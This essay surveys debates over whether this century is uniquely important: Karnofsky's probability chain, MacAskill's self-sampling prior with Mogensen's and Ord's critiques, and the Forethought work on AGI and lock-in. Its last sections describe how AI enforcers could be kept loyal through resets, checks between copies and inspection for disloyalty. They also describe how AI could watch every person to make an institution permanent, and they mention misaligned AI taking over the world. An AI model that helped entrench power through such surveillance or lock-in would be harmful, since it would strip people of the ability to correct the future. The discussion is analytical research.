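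Each figure after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last 50% therefore applies only if something has already replaced humans as the main force, which has about a one-in-three chance, so this scenario adds about one in six to the overall chance of expansion through the galaxy. The total stays below a half as long as expansion is less likely than not in the other two-thirds of cases. This is consistent with Karnofsky's view that, more likely than not, no civilisation from Earth will ever spread through the galaxy.

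The table below shows how the result changes with the factors. In a supplement to the Cold Takes series, Karnofsky said he could sympathise with estimates that put the probability of transformative AI by 2100 anywhere from one in three to 80–90%.

| Assumption | AI by 2100 | Humans displaced | Galactic civilisation possible | Weaker meaning | Stronger meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's figures | 67% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 17% |
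| His lowest reasonable figure for AI | 33% | 50% | 50% | 17% | 8% |
| His highest | 90% | 50% | 50% | 45% | 23% |
| Davidson's 20% for AGI | 20% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| AI certain to arrive | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Humans probably stay in charge | 67% | 20% | 50% | 13% | 7% |
| Galactic civilisation very unlikely | 67% | 50% | 10% | 33% | 3% |
| All three lower | 33% | 25% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
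| All three higher | 90% | 75% | 75% | 68% | 51% |

Faster progress in AI directly affects only the first factor. Someone who has become certain since 2021 that transformative AI will arrive by 2100, but who still accepts Karnofsky's other figures, should raise the stronger result only from 17% to 25%. The other two factors matter just as much to that result and have far less research behind them. Cotra and Davidson built detailed models of when AI would arrive, but Karnofsky had no similar model of whether humans would stay in charge or whether a galactic civilisation would be stable. A reader who lowers all three estimates can reach 2% instead of 17% without calling any single step very unlikely.

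### "All possible views about humanity's future are wild"

Many readers reject the conclusion before considering any of the factors, as Karnofsky himself did for years. If it is right, we live at the start of the brief period in which an almost lifeless galaxy becomes populated, and ours is the one star among hundreds of billions whose inhabitants populate it. A listener may think it much more likely that the speaker has delusions of grandeur. Karnofsky replies that the alternatives are strange too.

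On the view Karnofsky calls "conservative", people will settle the galaxy but will need far longer than a century. They might need 500 years, about as long as modern science has existed, or, if civilisations keep collapsing, 100,000 years, ten times as long as civilisation has existed. When Karnofsky draws the 100,000-year version as a timeline of the galaxy, it looks identical to his own. On a chart a thousand pixels wide that covered only the 13.8 billion years since the universe began, 100,000 years would take up less than a hundredth of a pixel. Even if settlers travelled no faster than a fast spacecraft of today and took 1.4 billion years to reach the edge of the galaxy, people alive now would still be among the earliest who will ever live.

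The "sceptical" view is that no civilisation from Earth will ever fill the galaxy. Karnofsky lists possible reasons, most of which require a bold belief of their own.

| Why it might never happen | What one then has to believe |
|---|---|
| Lasting settlement is impossible | Engineers will not solve the problems even in 100,000 years |
| People don't want to do it | Everyone who could do it declines, or someone always stops them |
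| Humanity destroys itself first | Nothing that could spread is left, including misaligned AI |
| Aliens fill the galaxy first | They failed to do so for over 13 billion years and succeed in the next 1.5 billion |
| Aliens are already here and hiding | They leave the energy of every star we can see apparently unused |

He adds that we may be living in a dream or a simulation, which is hardly a more ordinary idea.

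Karnofsky would not call our situation wild if we lived in a crowded galaxy with records of how our ancestors settled it, or if spaceflight and computers seemed permanently out of reach. But expansion through the galaxy looks feasible, and nobody seems to have done it. If astronomers found signs of intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, he would change his view considerably, because whatever had stopped the others from spreading would probably stop us too. Sagan and Ann Druyan saw a lesson in humility in a photograph of the Earth as a pale dot, while Karnofsky sees a real chance that a galaxy-wide civilisation will begin there.

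This is a good argument that we live in a special era, but not that we live in a special century. If 100 years and 100,000 years look the same on the chart, it can't help us choose between them. If expansion is equally likely to begin in any of the next 1,000 centuries, the chance that it begins in this one is one in 1,000. Karnofsky uses that figure and accepts that it is about a hundred times too low to support his 15–30%. Critics dispute whether even one in 1,000 is too high a prior probability. Most of the remaining support has to come from evidence about AI.

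Patel made a related point on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying he did not see why a strange century should be any more likely to produce transformative AI. Karnofsky replied that the strangeness of our time was only one of several arguments. He used it to keep people from immediately dismissing the AI forecasts, but the forecasts still had to be good.

The reply to sceptics also proves less than its title suggests. A sceptic need not be confident about any single obstacle. Suppose there are six independent obstacles, each with a 30% chance of preventing expansion for ever. The chance of getting past all six is then about 12%. Someone can therefore think expansion unlikely without making a bold assumption, though being nearly certain that it will never happen does require one. Karnofsky gives the obstacles a combined probability of more than half, so he and a moderate sceptic disagree mainly about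 how high that probability is.

The word "wild" also describes both astronomers' observation that the galaxy is empty and the forecast that AI will transform the world by 2100. Accepting the observation is no reason to accept weaker evidence for the forecast.

One critic thought Karnofsky's repeated warnings that his claims sound wild were a way to disarm readers by teaching them to distrust their own doubts. Karnofsky, however, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he chose the title so people would know he was saying something crazy and would expect him to defend it.

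### Vague terms

The best-known complaint about Karnofsky's wording is that he gives no measure for comparing centuries. He replied in the Cold Takes series that he would still think his general idea was right if something more remarkable happened five billion years from now.

Karnofsky imagines bacteria claiming to live in the most important five-billion-year period because complex animals would evolve in it. Someone in the Scientific Revolution might have claimed the most important millennium, and a digital person in 2080 might claim the most important decade. He says they could all be right. This reply leaves his picture of the future intact but gives up the title's claim that this century is the most important, because if history keeps speeding up, a century is just a convenient unit for people who live about that long.

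Critics also found "transformative AI" too vague to forecast. One noted that the world economy grew almost threefold from 1760 to 1840, during the Industrial Revolution, and about thirtyfold from 1940 to 2020. Computers were an important part of the second period, so someone could argue that ordinary software had already changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky agreed that the definition was not precise enough for professional forecasters, but thought most people could see what he meant.

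They probably can, but the objection still weakens his numbers. A 50% chance by 2060 is hard to check if people in 2060 could disagree about whether the event had happened. The phrase "no longer the main force in world events" has the same problem, and he proposed no test for it.

The definition of PASTA refers to the work needed to "speed up" science and technology, without specifying by how much. A reader pointed out that scientists have been handing work to machines for generations, beginning with calculation, and that growth has stayed ordinary. If machines went from doing 90% of research to doing 99% over many years, growth might stay ordinary even then. Karnofsky replied that at some degree of automation, science would progress far faster than it ever has, citing the feedback loop and Roodman's projection of past growth. He conceded that this was not self-evident and that he had not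 tightly proved it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said the best criticism of his whole argument was that a single step left to humans could hold everything else back.

The complaint about speed matters most because the answer affects whether the conclusion is true. A better definition of "important" would change only how people describe the conclusion. If PASTA sped up research by a tenth, digital people and galactic settlement might still come eventually, but there would be little reason to expect them this century.

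### Long chains of plausible steps

The economist Philip Trammell described how an argument with many steps can mislead the people who accept it. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and each step convinces four out of five people who consider it. Only about 11 people in 100 will accept all ten, and the other 89 will drop out at different steps. Whichever sceptic a believer talks to, most people who have considered that sceptic's objection will have rejected it. The believers will therefore feel very secure, even though almost nine in ten people have rejected the argument.

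Trammell concluded that widespread disagreement is some evidence against such an argument, even when each person's reason for disagreeing looks weak. Other critics added that people who find an idea absurd seldom spend years refuting it. The published case for the idea may then look stronger than it is, because most of the work on it comes from supporters. Vivid detail can also mislead. Each detail in Karnofsky's account of digital people makes the scenario easier to picture but less likely to match the future.

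Karnofsky has a good reply to part of this criticism. He multiplies the probabilities of his steps, rather than assuming that a string of plausible steps makes a plausible conclusion, and gets about one in six for the stronger meaning. The criticism has more force against the premise he left out of the multiplication, that people can foresee how to affect the outcome. If that premise has a 50% chance of being true, the one in six falls to one in twelve.

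Trammell's example also assumes that the argument has only one route to its conclusion, but humans could lose their place in several ways. If there were a 20% chance of a world run by digital people, a 20% chance of one run by misaligned AI and a 10% chance of something else, the chance of humans losing their place would be 50%, even though no single scenario was likely. For the same reason, Karnofsky calls digital people only the best example he can think of, and a reader who finds them far-fetched could still accept the third premise.

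The weight this disagreement deserves also depends on why people reject the argument. An engineer who has thought about self-copying machines and concluded that they can't work provides evidence against it, but someone who stops at the first mention of the galaxy because it sounds like science fiction provides hardly any. In 2021 there were few objectors like the engineer because, as Karnofsky noted, no field of experts studied these claims.

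## 2019 to 2023: whether it is too unlikely that our century is special

A sceptic can object, before weighing any evidence about AI, that our century is very unlikely to be the one that matters most. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill made this case in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He revised it for the 2020 chapter in which he tested Parfit's remarks about the hinge of history. Both came out before Karnofsky's series, but the objection applies to it directly. Karnofsky says a very similar argument was probably the biggest source of his past hesitation.

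### What makes a time influential

MacAskill measures a time by its influentialness, which is how much expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time. The measure depends on what people could do, not what they did. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics would have been highly influential even if they never tried. It also depends on what people know. If a hunter-gatherer could have changed the whole human future but had no way of knowing it, the moment was pivotal but not influential.

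MacAskill's version of the hinge of history claim is that we are among the very most influential people out of the astronomical number who will ever live. He suggests reading "very most influential" as the top million. His claim is closer to Karnofsky's stronger meaning of "most important century", combined with the premise that people can affect the outcome. An upheaval that nobody could steer would make this the most important century in Karnofsky's weaker sense, but would not make anyone alive today influential.

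### A random sample of everyone who ever lives

MacAskill takes his prior from Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which you should reason, before looking at any particular evidence, as if you were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. For example, Scotland has 5.4 million people, so the prior probability that a given Scot is among its 100 funniest is 100 in 5.4 million. He applies the same rule to influence.

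1. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. With a billion people in each century, 10^16 people are still to come.
2. The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars. If people settled 0.1% of them and each supported as many lives as the Earth, the total would be 10^24, or a trillion trillion.
3. The chance that a random member of this population is among the million most influential is 10^6 / 10^24, or one in a million trillion.

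That is about the chance of being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. Even if only a hundred trillion people were yet to come, the chance would be one in 100 million.

Evidence can overcome a low prior if it is strong enough. Statisticians measure its strength with the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill estimated that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and one convention treats 100 as decisive. He saw no reason to give the arguments that AI or extinction risk makes our time special much more weight than one good trial, because they were informal, concerned future events and had faced few outside critics.

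### Unlikely claims and fishy ones

People rightly believe some extremely improbable things. Any sequence you deal from a shuffled pack of cards had a prior probability of about one in 10^68, yet you can reasonably believe that you dealt it. Perfect order, suit by suit, is as likely as any other sequence if the pack was shuffled. But seeing it should make you suspect that nobody shuffled the pack, because an unshuffled pack would quite likely be in that order. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when a reasonably plausible alternative explains the evidence much better.

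MacAskill thinks the hinge of history claim is suspicious because we may have reached it through bad reasoning. People notice events around them more easily than events in the distant past or future. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to crush the feudal lords, telling him that this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill adds that people who, like him, want the world to take extinction more seriously have a motive to overstate the danger.

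In a numerical example from the 2019 post, people at the real hinge would certainly see signs of it, and people in one of every hundred other centuries would see signs that looked just as good. Early Christians and people who lived through the Reformation or the world wars might have seen such signs. The signs then have a Bayes factor of 100, which raises a prior of one in 100,000 to only about one in 1,000.

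The one-in-a-hundred figure is a guess, and it depends on how specific the signs are. Wars and new religions have given many generations reason to think their own time was momentous, but hardly any generation has seen machines begin to do scientific research. Evidence of that kind should therefore appear in far fewer ordinary centuries.

### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill also has an argument that needs no prior. A well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to improve the distant future would have believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of piles of straw, seen slavery as natural, and had no idea how long humanity might last. We should want that person to have passed their money on to us instead of spending it. MacAskill thinks the same is true, less clearly, of people in 1920 or 1970, since scientists worked out the idea of a nuclear winter only in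 the 1980s. If people have become more influential as they learned more, and will go on learning, then people after us should be more influential than we are.

Carl Shulman, a researcher whom MacAskill credits as a particular influence on his thinking, objected in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that this underrates what people could have done earlier. He argued that donations become more valuable as knowledge grows, but the best opportunities also get taken. Turing and Good had already discussed the dangers of AI when almost nobody was working on them, and founding a field does far more good per person than enlarging an established one by 1%. The campaign to eradicate smallpox was also much more cost-effective than the health programmes donors can support today.

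The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, then MacAskill's colleague at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, attacked the logic of MacAskill's argument. Mogensen (2022) points out in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that the argument assumes we are more influential than everyone before us. MacAskill's own rule for setting priors, self-sampling, makes that very unlikely. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the rule gives us at most a one in 100,000 chance of being among the million most influential so far.

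Mogensen also says that we cannot decide whether to save from the trend MacAskill describes. If spending and investing have always done equal amounts of good, and both do more good in each century than in the last, then our spending achieves more than spending did in 1600 and less than our descendants' spending will, but investing today is still no better than spending. Whether to save depends on how much good investing does compared with spending, and MacAskill compares only what people in different periods could achieve by spending.

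The distinction between spending and investing is also unclear. MacAskill treats time used to recruit more altruists as investment, yet he seems to treat shaping a religion's values for centuries as spending. Mogensen considers defining investment as any use of resources for the sake of the distant future, but then everything a longtermist does would count as investment, and there would be no choice to make between the two. The example of 1600 is still a good reason to expect later people to find mistakes in our plans, but it is a much weaker reason to put money in a fund.

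### What MacAskill grants to the other side

MacAskill accepts that our time is unusual in ways that should move us far from the prior. Everyone lives on one planet. Civilisation is tiny compared with what it might become, so each person has an unusually large share of its resources. We can also talk to almost anyone almost instantly, whereas a message would take four years to reach the nearest other star and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

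A civilisation on a single planet is also easier to destroy, but he gives this less weight because asteroids large enough to threaten humanity hit the Earth only about once in 100 million years, and a hostile superintelligence could follow people to a second planet. People may also stay close to the Earth for tens of thousands of years, in which case our century shares these features with hundreds of others.

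He considers fast growth the strongest argument against his view. The economy cannot keep growing at its recent pace for 10,000 years, so periods like ours must be rare. Rapid progress also makes it more likely that people will soon discover whichever technology determines the future. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around us.

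This narrows the search to about a hundred centuries without favouring ours. Spreading the 10% evenly over them gives each century 0.1%. In 2019 MacAskill put the chance that we live at the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, and said the range felt very made-up and unstable. It is at least a hundred times higher than the priors of one in 100,000 or one in a million that he had suggested in the same post. If a few general facts about growth and planets can raise the probability that much, better evidence about AI may be able to overcome a tiny prior too.

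### Mogensen's correction

MacAskill's definition assumes that humanity will survive and fill the galaxy, but Parfit used "the hinge of history" to mean a time when survival is in doubt. Mogensen observes that if we knew a trillion trillion people would follow us, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent. The number of future people therefore has to be uncertain, which changes the calculation of how likely our century is to be special.

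Let N be the number of people alive now or in the future, in millions. If we knew N, the chance of being among the million most influential of them would be 1/N. Since we don't, we have to average 1/N over all the values N might have, weighted by their probabilities. This gives the expected value E(1/N), which is different from 1/E(N), or 1 divided by the expected number of people. MacAskill's 2019 post used the second method, with centuries in place of people. It multiplied a possible trillion years by a 0.01% chance of lasting that long to get a million expected centuries, and so a prior of one in a million.

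Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, so N is 7,700. To complete the example, suppose that in the other 90% of cases a trillion trillion people follow, so N is 10^18.

- E(N) is about 9 × 10^17, so 1/E(N) is about 1.1 × 10^-18.
- E(1/N) is about 0.1 / 7,700, or 1.3 × 10^-5, which is one in 77,000.

The average of 1/N depends almost entirely on the short futures, even though the enormous ones almost entirely determine the average of N. The correct prior is therefore at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

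The mathematics is right, but nearly all of the increase comes from the possibility that we are the last generation. If a trillion trillion people follow us, the chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. MacAskill had corrected his post in March 2020 so that it dealt only with the case of a vast future. He argued that people who think we live in a time of perils are committed to this case, because they believe that humanity will probably have a vast future if it acts wisely now. Mogensen has shown that a low prior can't rule out that we are influential, but on self-sampling alone we would almost certainly not have influence over a vast future.

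### Should early times count for more?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, thought the error was treating all times alike. Extinction can happen only once, and a permanent lock-in would prevent any later one. Such an event is more likely to come early, because it can happen in a given century only if it hasn't happened already.

In his comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Ord used Laplace's rule, which Davidson later adapted for AI. Homo sapiens has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the kind of event that would make a century the most influential has not happened yet, the rule gives a one in 2,002 chance that it happens in the next century. But Ord preferred to measure history in lives instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so by this measure the next century is roughly a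 twentieth as long as all history so far, and the chance rises to about 5%. A version of the rule that gives more weight to very high and very low rates lowers the chance to 2.5%.

MacAskill replied that the rule produces absurd results in other cases. It would have required the first person to believe there was a 50% chance that nobody stronger would ever exist, even knowing billions would follow. If only three people were ever going to live, the chances the rule gives them of being the most influential would add up to three quarters, when they should add up to one because one of the three must be. The answer also changes if the count begins with the first farmers or the first computers instead of the first humans. The rule also implies only a one in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without the event.

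Ord accepted that this last result counted against the rule. In reply to the example about strength, he said he would use the rule only where an early event prevents later ones, whereas one person's strength doesn't stop someone stronger from being born. He also objected that MacAskill's approach seems to leave almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century, whatever the evidence.

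MacAskill and Ord moved closer together over the course of the debate. MacAskill said he was sympathetic to giving early people more weight, though less than Ord gave them. Ord said that if the prior falls over time at an unknown rate, it can't establish either MacAskill's conclusion or its opposite. By the time the chapter appeared, MacAskill considered Ord's proposal a red herring and thought that the reasons for favouring early times belonged with the evidence. This is partly a difference in method, because the final probability is the same whether someone counts a fact in the prior or in the evidence, provided they count it only once.

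### Being early and being influential

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued that the real surprise is that we live so early in human history. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in ten trillion. He supposed that about a tenth of all the people so far are alive today, which makes being in the most influential century only about ten times as unlikely as being this early. So anyone who believes that humanity has a vast future ahead already accepts most of the improbability.

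Shlegeris also thought it plausible that people who live early in history would matter more, partly because, as Parfit had said, humanity would be much harder to wipe out once it had spread to many worlds. But this is a reason to think that early times matter more in general, not that this century matters more than the next.

Someone who finds it too improbable that we are early can conclude instead that few people will come after us. This is the doomsday argument. In the example in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, a long future contains 1,000 times as many people as a short one. Our particular place in the order of births is then 1,000 times likelier if the future is short, so

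P(short, given our place) = P(short) / (P(short) + P(long)/1,000)

Someone who initially gives a short future a 1% chance should raise that to about 91%, which many people take as a sign that something is wrong with the reasoning. One remedy, the self-indication assumption, first multiplies the probability of each possible future by the number of people in it, on the grounds that you are more likely to exist in a larger population. The two adjustments cancel exactly, and the chance returns to 1%. MacAskill accepts this remedy but says it doesn't affect his argument, because it makes a vast future as likely as before without making us any more likely to be influential within it.

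*The Noonday Argument* (2021) raises a different problem for self-sampling. The reasoning that favours a small future population also favours the idea that you are the only conscious being ever to exist. This is a good reason to distrust self-sampling as a way to work out how many people exist. MacAskill, however, uses it only to rank people within a population whose size he has already assumed.

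We might also seem early because we live in a simulation. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* suggests that our descendants would simulate the most influential period more often than any other, so seeming to live in it is evidence of being simulated. Shulman replied that the people in the real period could still have nearly all the influence. If they could affect 10^60 future lives, and their descendants simulated them 10^50 times, the simulated lives would be a tiny part of what was at stake. MacAskill dropped the simulation argument from the chapter.

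### How much evidence each prior demands

Before looking at AI, Karnofsky gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that launches a galactic civilisation. A 10% chance of a launch within the next 100 centuries gives the same figure. The table compares this with the other starting points.

| Starting point | Prior probability | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling, a trillion trillion people to come | 1 in 10^18 | about 10^17 |
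| Self-sampling, a hundred trillion people to come | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |
| Mogensen's example | at least 1 in 77,000 | at most 8,600 |
| Ord, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 220 |
| Karnofsky | 1 in 1,000 | 110 |
| Ord, counting people | 1 in 20 | 2 |

These probabilities are for different claims. MacAskill and Mogensen ask how influential particular people are, Ord asks when a decisive event will happen, and Karnofsky asks when a galactic civilisation will begin. Still, the table shows that the dispute is mostly about the prior. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 300 would raise Karnofsky's prior of one in 1,000 to about 23%, but would make little difference under the strictest version of self-sampling.

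To get from one in 1,000 to his own 15–30%, Karnofsky needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 180 to 430. Evidence about AI could be that strong. If research-capable AI is what will launch the civilisation, people will see machines close to doing research in only one or two of the thousand centuries. Evidence that such AI is near would then be hundreds of times more likely in the century of the launch than in a typical one. This argument depends heavily on its assumption about AI's role, which may be wrong, since AI might automate research without leading to the settlement of other stars for a very long time.

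Karnofsky is also wary of any rule that would reliably lead people to the wrong answer if they did live in the most important century. Presumably some people will live in it, and he doesn't think they can count on having overwhelming evidence that they do. A defender of self-sampling could reply that the rule gives almost everyone else the right answer. That would be a good defence if all mistakes were equally serious, but on MacAskill's own definition, the people who get the wrong answer are the ones whose decisions matter most.

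### Spending now or investing for later

MacAskill chose his definition to help altruists decide when to use their money. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the return exceeds world economic growth by one percentage point, the fund's share of the economy also grows sevenfold. The people who inherit the fund should also know more than we do. If civilisation may last for billions of years, waiting two centuries uses up only a tiny part of the future. He therefore thought that longtermists should generally invest, which for him included recruiting others, unless the present offered opportunities that later ones could not match.

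The figure of 17,000 assumes that the fund survives and its trustees stay faithful to its purpose. If there were a 2% chance each year of losing everything to war, theft, confiscation or a change in the trustees' aims, the expected gain over 200 years would fall to about 300-fold. At 5% a year, the expected value would be less than the original sum.

It also makes sense for donors to spread their spending over time, because each extra dollar spent in a period usually does less good than the last. Shulman gave the example of logarithmic returns, under which a period ten times as influential as another should get ten times the money.

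Donors also don't need to know whether ours is the most influential time in all of history, because they can't send money to the past and probably can't send it a million years ahead. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* supposes that the best time to spend is some 20-year period in the next 1,000 years. The prior probability that we are in it is then one in 50, which is low enough to justify some scepticism but not to settle the question. MacAskill also considers a version limited to 1,000 years. He finds it much more plausible than the original claim, but still thinks later centuries are likely to offer better opportunities, because the features that make ours unusual will probably last a few hundred years.

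The same essay gives a reason to doubt that our heirs will have better values. Societies closer to our own time may seem more enlightened only because they are more like ours. If morality changes like fashion, our descendants might spend the money on things we would deplore. MacAskill expects real moral progress, but he accepted in 2019 that people who don't believe in it have much less reason to wait.

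Shlegeris pointed out that a low prior for being influential can't support investing either. If money reliably grows for centuries, everyone alive today can do far more good than most people who will ever live by saving early. That would make us extraordinarily influential in the ordinary sense of the word, which is very unlikely under that prior.

He agreed that some work on AI would be more useful closer to the arrival of powerful systems, because researchers would then know what those systems are like. But he took this as a reason to train people who would be ready in a few decades, rather than to build up a general fund for unknown purposes. The case for a general fund also depends on how soon transformative AI arrives. Money invested at 5% grows only about 2.7-fold over 20 years. If transformative AI arrives within that time and its effects are lasting, a donor who waits two centuries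 will have missed the chance to influence it.

### How MacAskill changed his mind

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He said that the next five or ten years "really are a special time". He expected unusually fast progress towards AGI during this period because investment was turning AI from a tiny fraction of the economy into quite a large one, which can happen only once.

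One reason was that he had changed his mind about how to forecast. Since 2017 he had been comparing people who expected broad trends to continue with people who reasoned from the details of how something worked. He thought those who reasoned from details had done better on the coronavirus pandemic, the arrival of a vaccine, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. In early 2020, for example, anyone who took the exponential growth of infections seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change. He admitted that he had kept no formal score, and that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, mostly didn't share his new views.

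His other reason was that the evidence about AI had become far stronger. In 2020 he had complained that the case for an AI turning point didn't rest on data or trends. Developers now had well-documented trends in computation and algorithms, and models that did fairly well on tests of machine-learning research.

He had given up the practical conclusion, but he didn't say in that discussion where the earlier argument had gone wrong. 80,000 Hours headed that part of the interview "Will was wrong(ish)", and his answer dealt with forecasting methods and evidence, not with self-sampling or Mogensen's correction.

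The change was also less abrupt than it may seem. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compared society to molten glass that might one day cool and set, an image that Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* quotes before criticising the theory of history behind it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for Forethought, the AI research organisation he had joined, he expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He therefore expects later centuries to settle most of what is still uncertain, and one of them could still be more influential than ours. But a third is far more than the ten-millionth that each century would settle if ten million centuries contributed equally.

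He later used his argument from growing knowledge for a different purpose. In 2020 he had favoured leaving money to wiser people in later centuries because today's best guesses about a good future were likely to contain errors that nobody could see yet. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in February 2026, he warned against trying to lock in those guesses permanently, because they may contain such errors. By then he was writing about practical projects to prepare for AGI, and he wanted to keep options open during a change that he thought might be only years away.

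## 2021 to 2026: whether choices made this century could last for billions of years

A century is the "most important" in Karnofsky's stronger sense only if something people decide in it still makes a difference billions of years later. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he called his earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and tried to improve on it a little. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman gave a much fuller argument in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023).

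### Why no ruler has managed it so far

Many emperors and dictators would have liked their societies to stay as they were for ever. Karnofsky lists reasons why they failed, and advanced AI could weaken nearly all of those reasons.

When rulers die, their successors may have different ideas. Digital people and AI systems governing on a founder's behalf would not age, so they could avoid this source of change. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was the biggest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, because something else usually removes dictators first.

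Generations also replace one another, and parents have never been able to decide what their children will believe. If nobody died and there was no room for newcomers, a population might hardly change. Designers could choose the values of any new minds they made.

Even the harshest governments have seen only a small part of what their subjects did, and they relied on soldiers and officials who could change sides. Loyal AI systems could both watch the population and fight for the government.

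Natural events such as droughts have disrupted societies, and so have inventions. Farming favoured people who accepted hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Better technology would protect a society from most natural events, and inventions would stop disrupting it once all the major ones had been made.

Finally, other societies can cause change. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. Outsiders can also change a society without invading it. Japan had almost given up guns, but its government decided to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Karnofsky thinks technology is less likely to remove this cause of change than the others, because advanced societies could still attack one another.

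### Storing a set of values

Finnveden and colleagues assume that developers have AGI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Founders who want to use it to control the distant future must first record what they want in enough detail to cover situations they can't imagine. Writing does this badly. The Bible, for example, still influences people, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it about technologies invented since.

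A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a simulation of a founder's brain, or an AGI that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length. This method would work whether the founders wanted every major decision to be democratic, a ban on certain weapons, or reverence for a particular religion.

The stored mind must also not decay. Digital computers store data as bits, each either 0 or 1, so a machine can compare several copies of a bit and correct any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, which is far worse than real hardware, and machines correct the copies at the end of every year. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip in the same year:

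3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

| Copies of each bit | Chance that the majority is wrong after a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 11 | 1 in 2 billion |
| 35 | 1 in 2.6 × 10^26 |

If a mind takes 10^15 bits to store, about one for each synapse on the higher estimates, then keeping 35 copies would leave a 0.4% chance of any error in a billion years. More efficient error-correcting codes need far less storage. Without the regular corrections, about 43% of the bits in each copy would be wrong after a century, and a majority vote would be of little use.

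The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A meteorite that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the founders would have to spread copies across the Earth and eventually across several planets. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

### Keeping the enforcers loyal

Perfect storage doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. AI systems that enforce a constitution for millions of years must keep learning about the world, and learning often changes people's values. If an AI system's values are as mixed up with the rest of its thinking as ours are, it might drift too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

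- The institution keeps the original judge unchanged and starts a fresh copy for each hard case.
- Several copies hear the evidence in different orders. If their verdicts differ, the order has influenced them.
- AI systems in routine jobs go back to a well-tested state at frequent intervals.
- Systems that need long experience, such as researchers, must get each new design past copies that have spent much less time on the problem.
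- Testers put the systems through simulated crises and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

MacAskill compares the first precaution to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution meant.

The hardest problem is telling drift from learning. If the judge rejects a founding principle after hearing a new argument, the judge may have been wrong before or may be wrong now. An institution that feared change could avoid such arguments, in the extreme case by halting philosophy and perhaps technology. Even incoherent values could last this way, because the institution would stop anyone from examining them closely. But an institution that halted technology too early might never be able to leave the Earth.

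The scheme also requires founders to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think the founders would need only an easier version of the solution, because human-level AI would be enough. A dominant institution could also ban rival systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods. If developers never solve the problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world. Constantly resetting and testing AI systems might be cruel if the systems can suffer, but unscrupulous founders could ignore that.

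### Surviving disasters and rivals

Finnveden and colleagues use Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of ending humanity or causing a permanent collapse. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions are dangerous mainly because their dust blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. AI systems don't need crops and could run on nuclear power. In one or two billion years the sun will make the Earth too hot for complex life, so an institution would probably have to spread to other stars to last much longer than that.

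To deal with human rivals, the institution could assign a separate AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight leading AI chips cost about $10 an hour, and together they probably had at least the computing power of a human brain. Watching eight billion people this way would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would cut that to $7 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that an institution would need to go so far. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

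All this assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power, for example because most of the world's major powers agreed to create it. Aliens could still be stronger, though Finnveden and colleagues think the institution probably wouldn't meet them for billions of years.

### Whether anyone would do it

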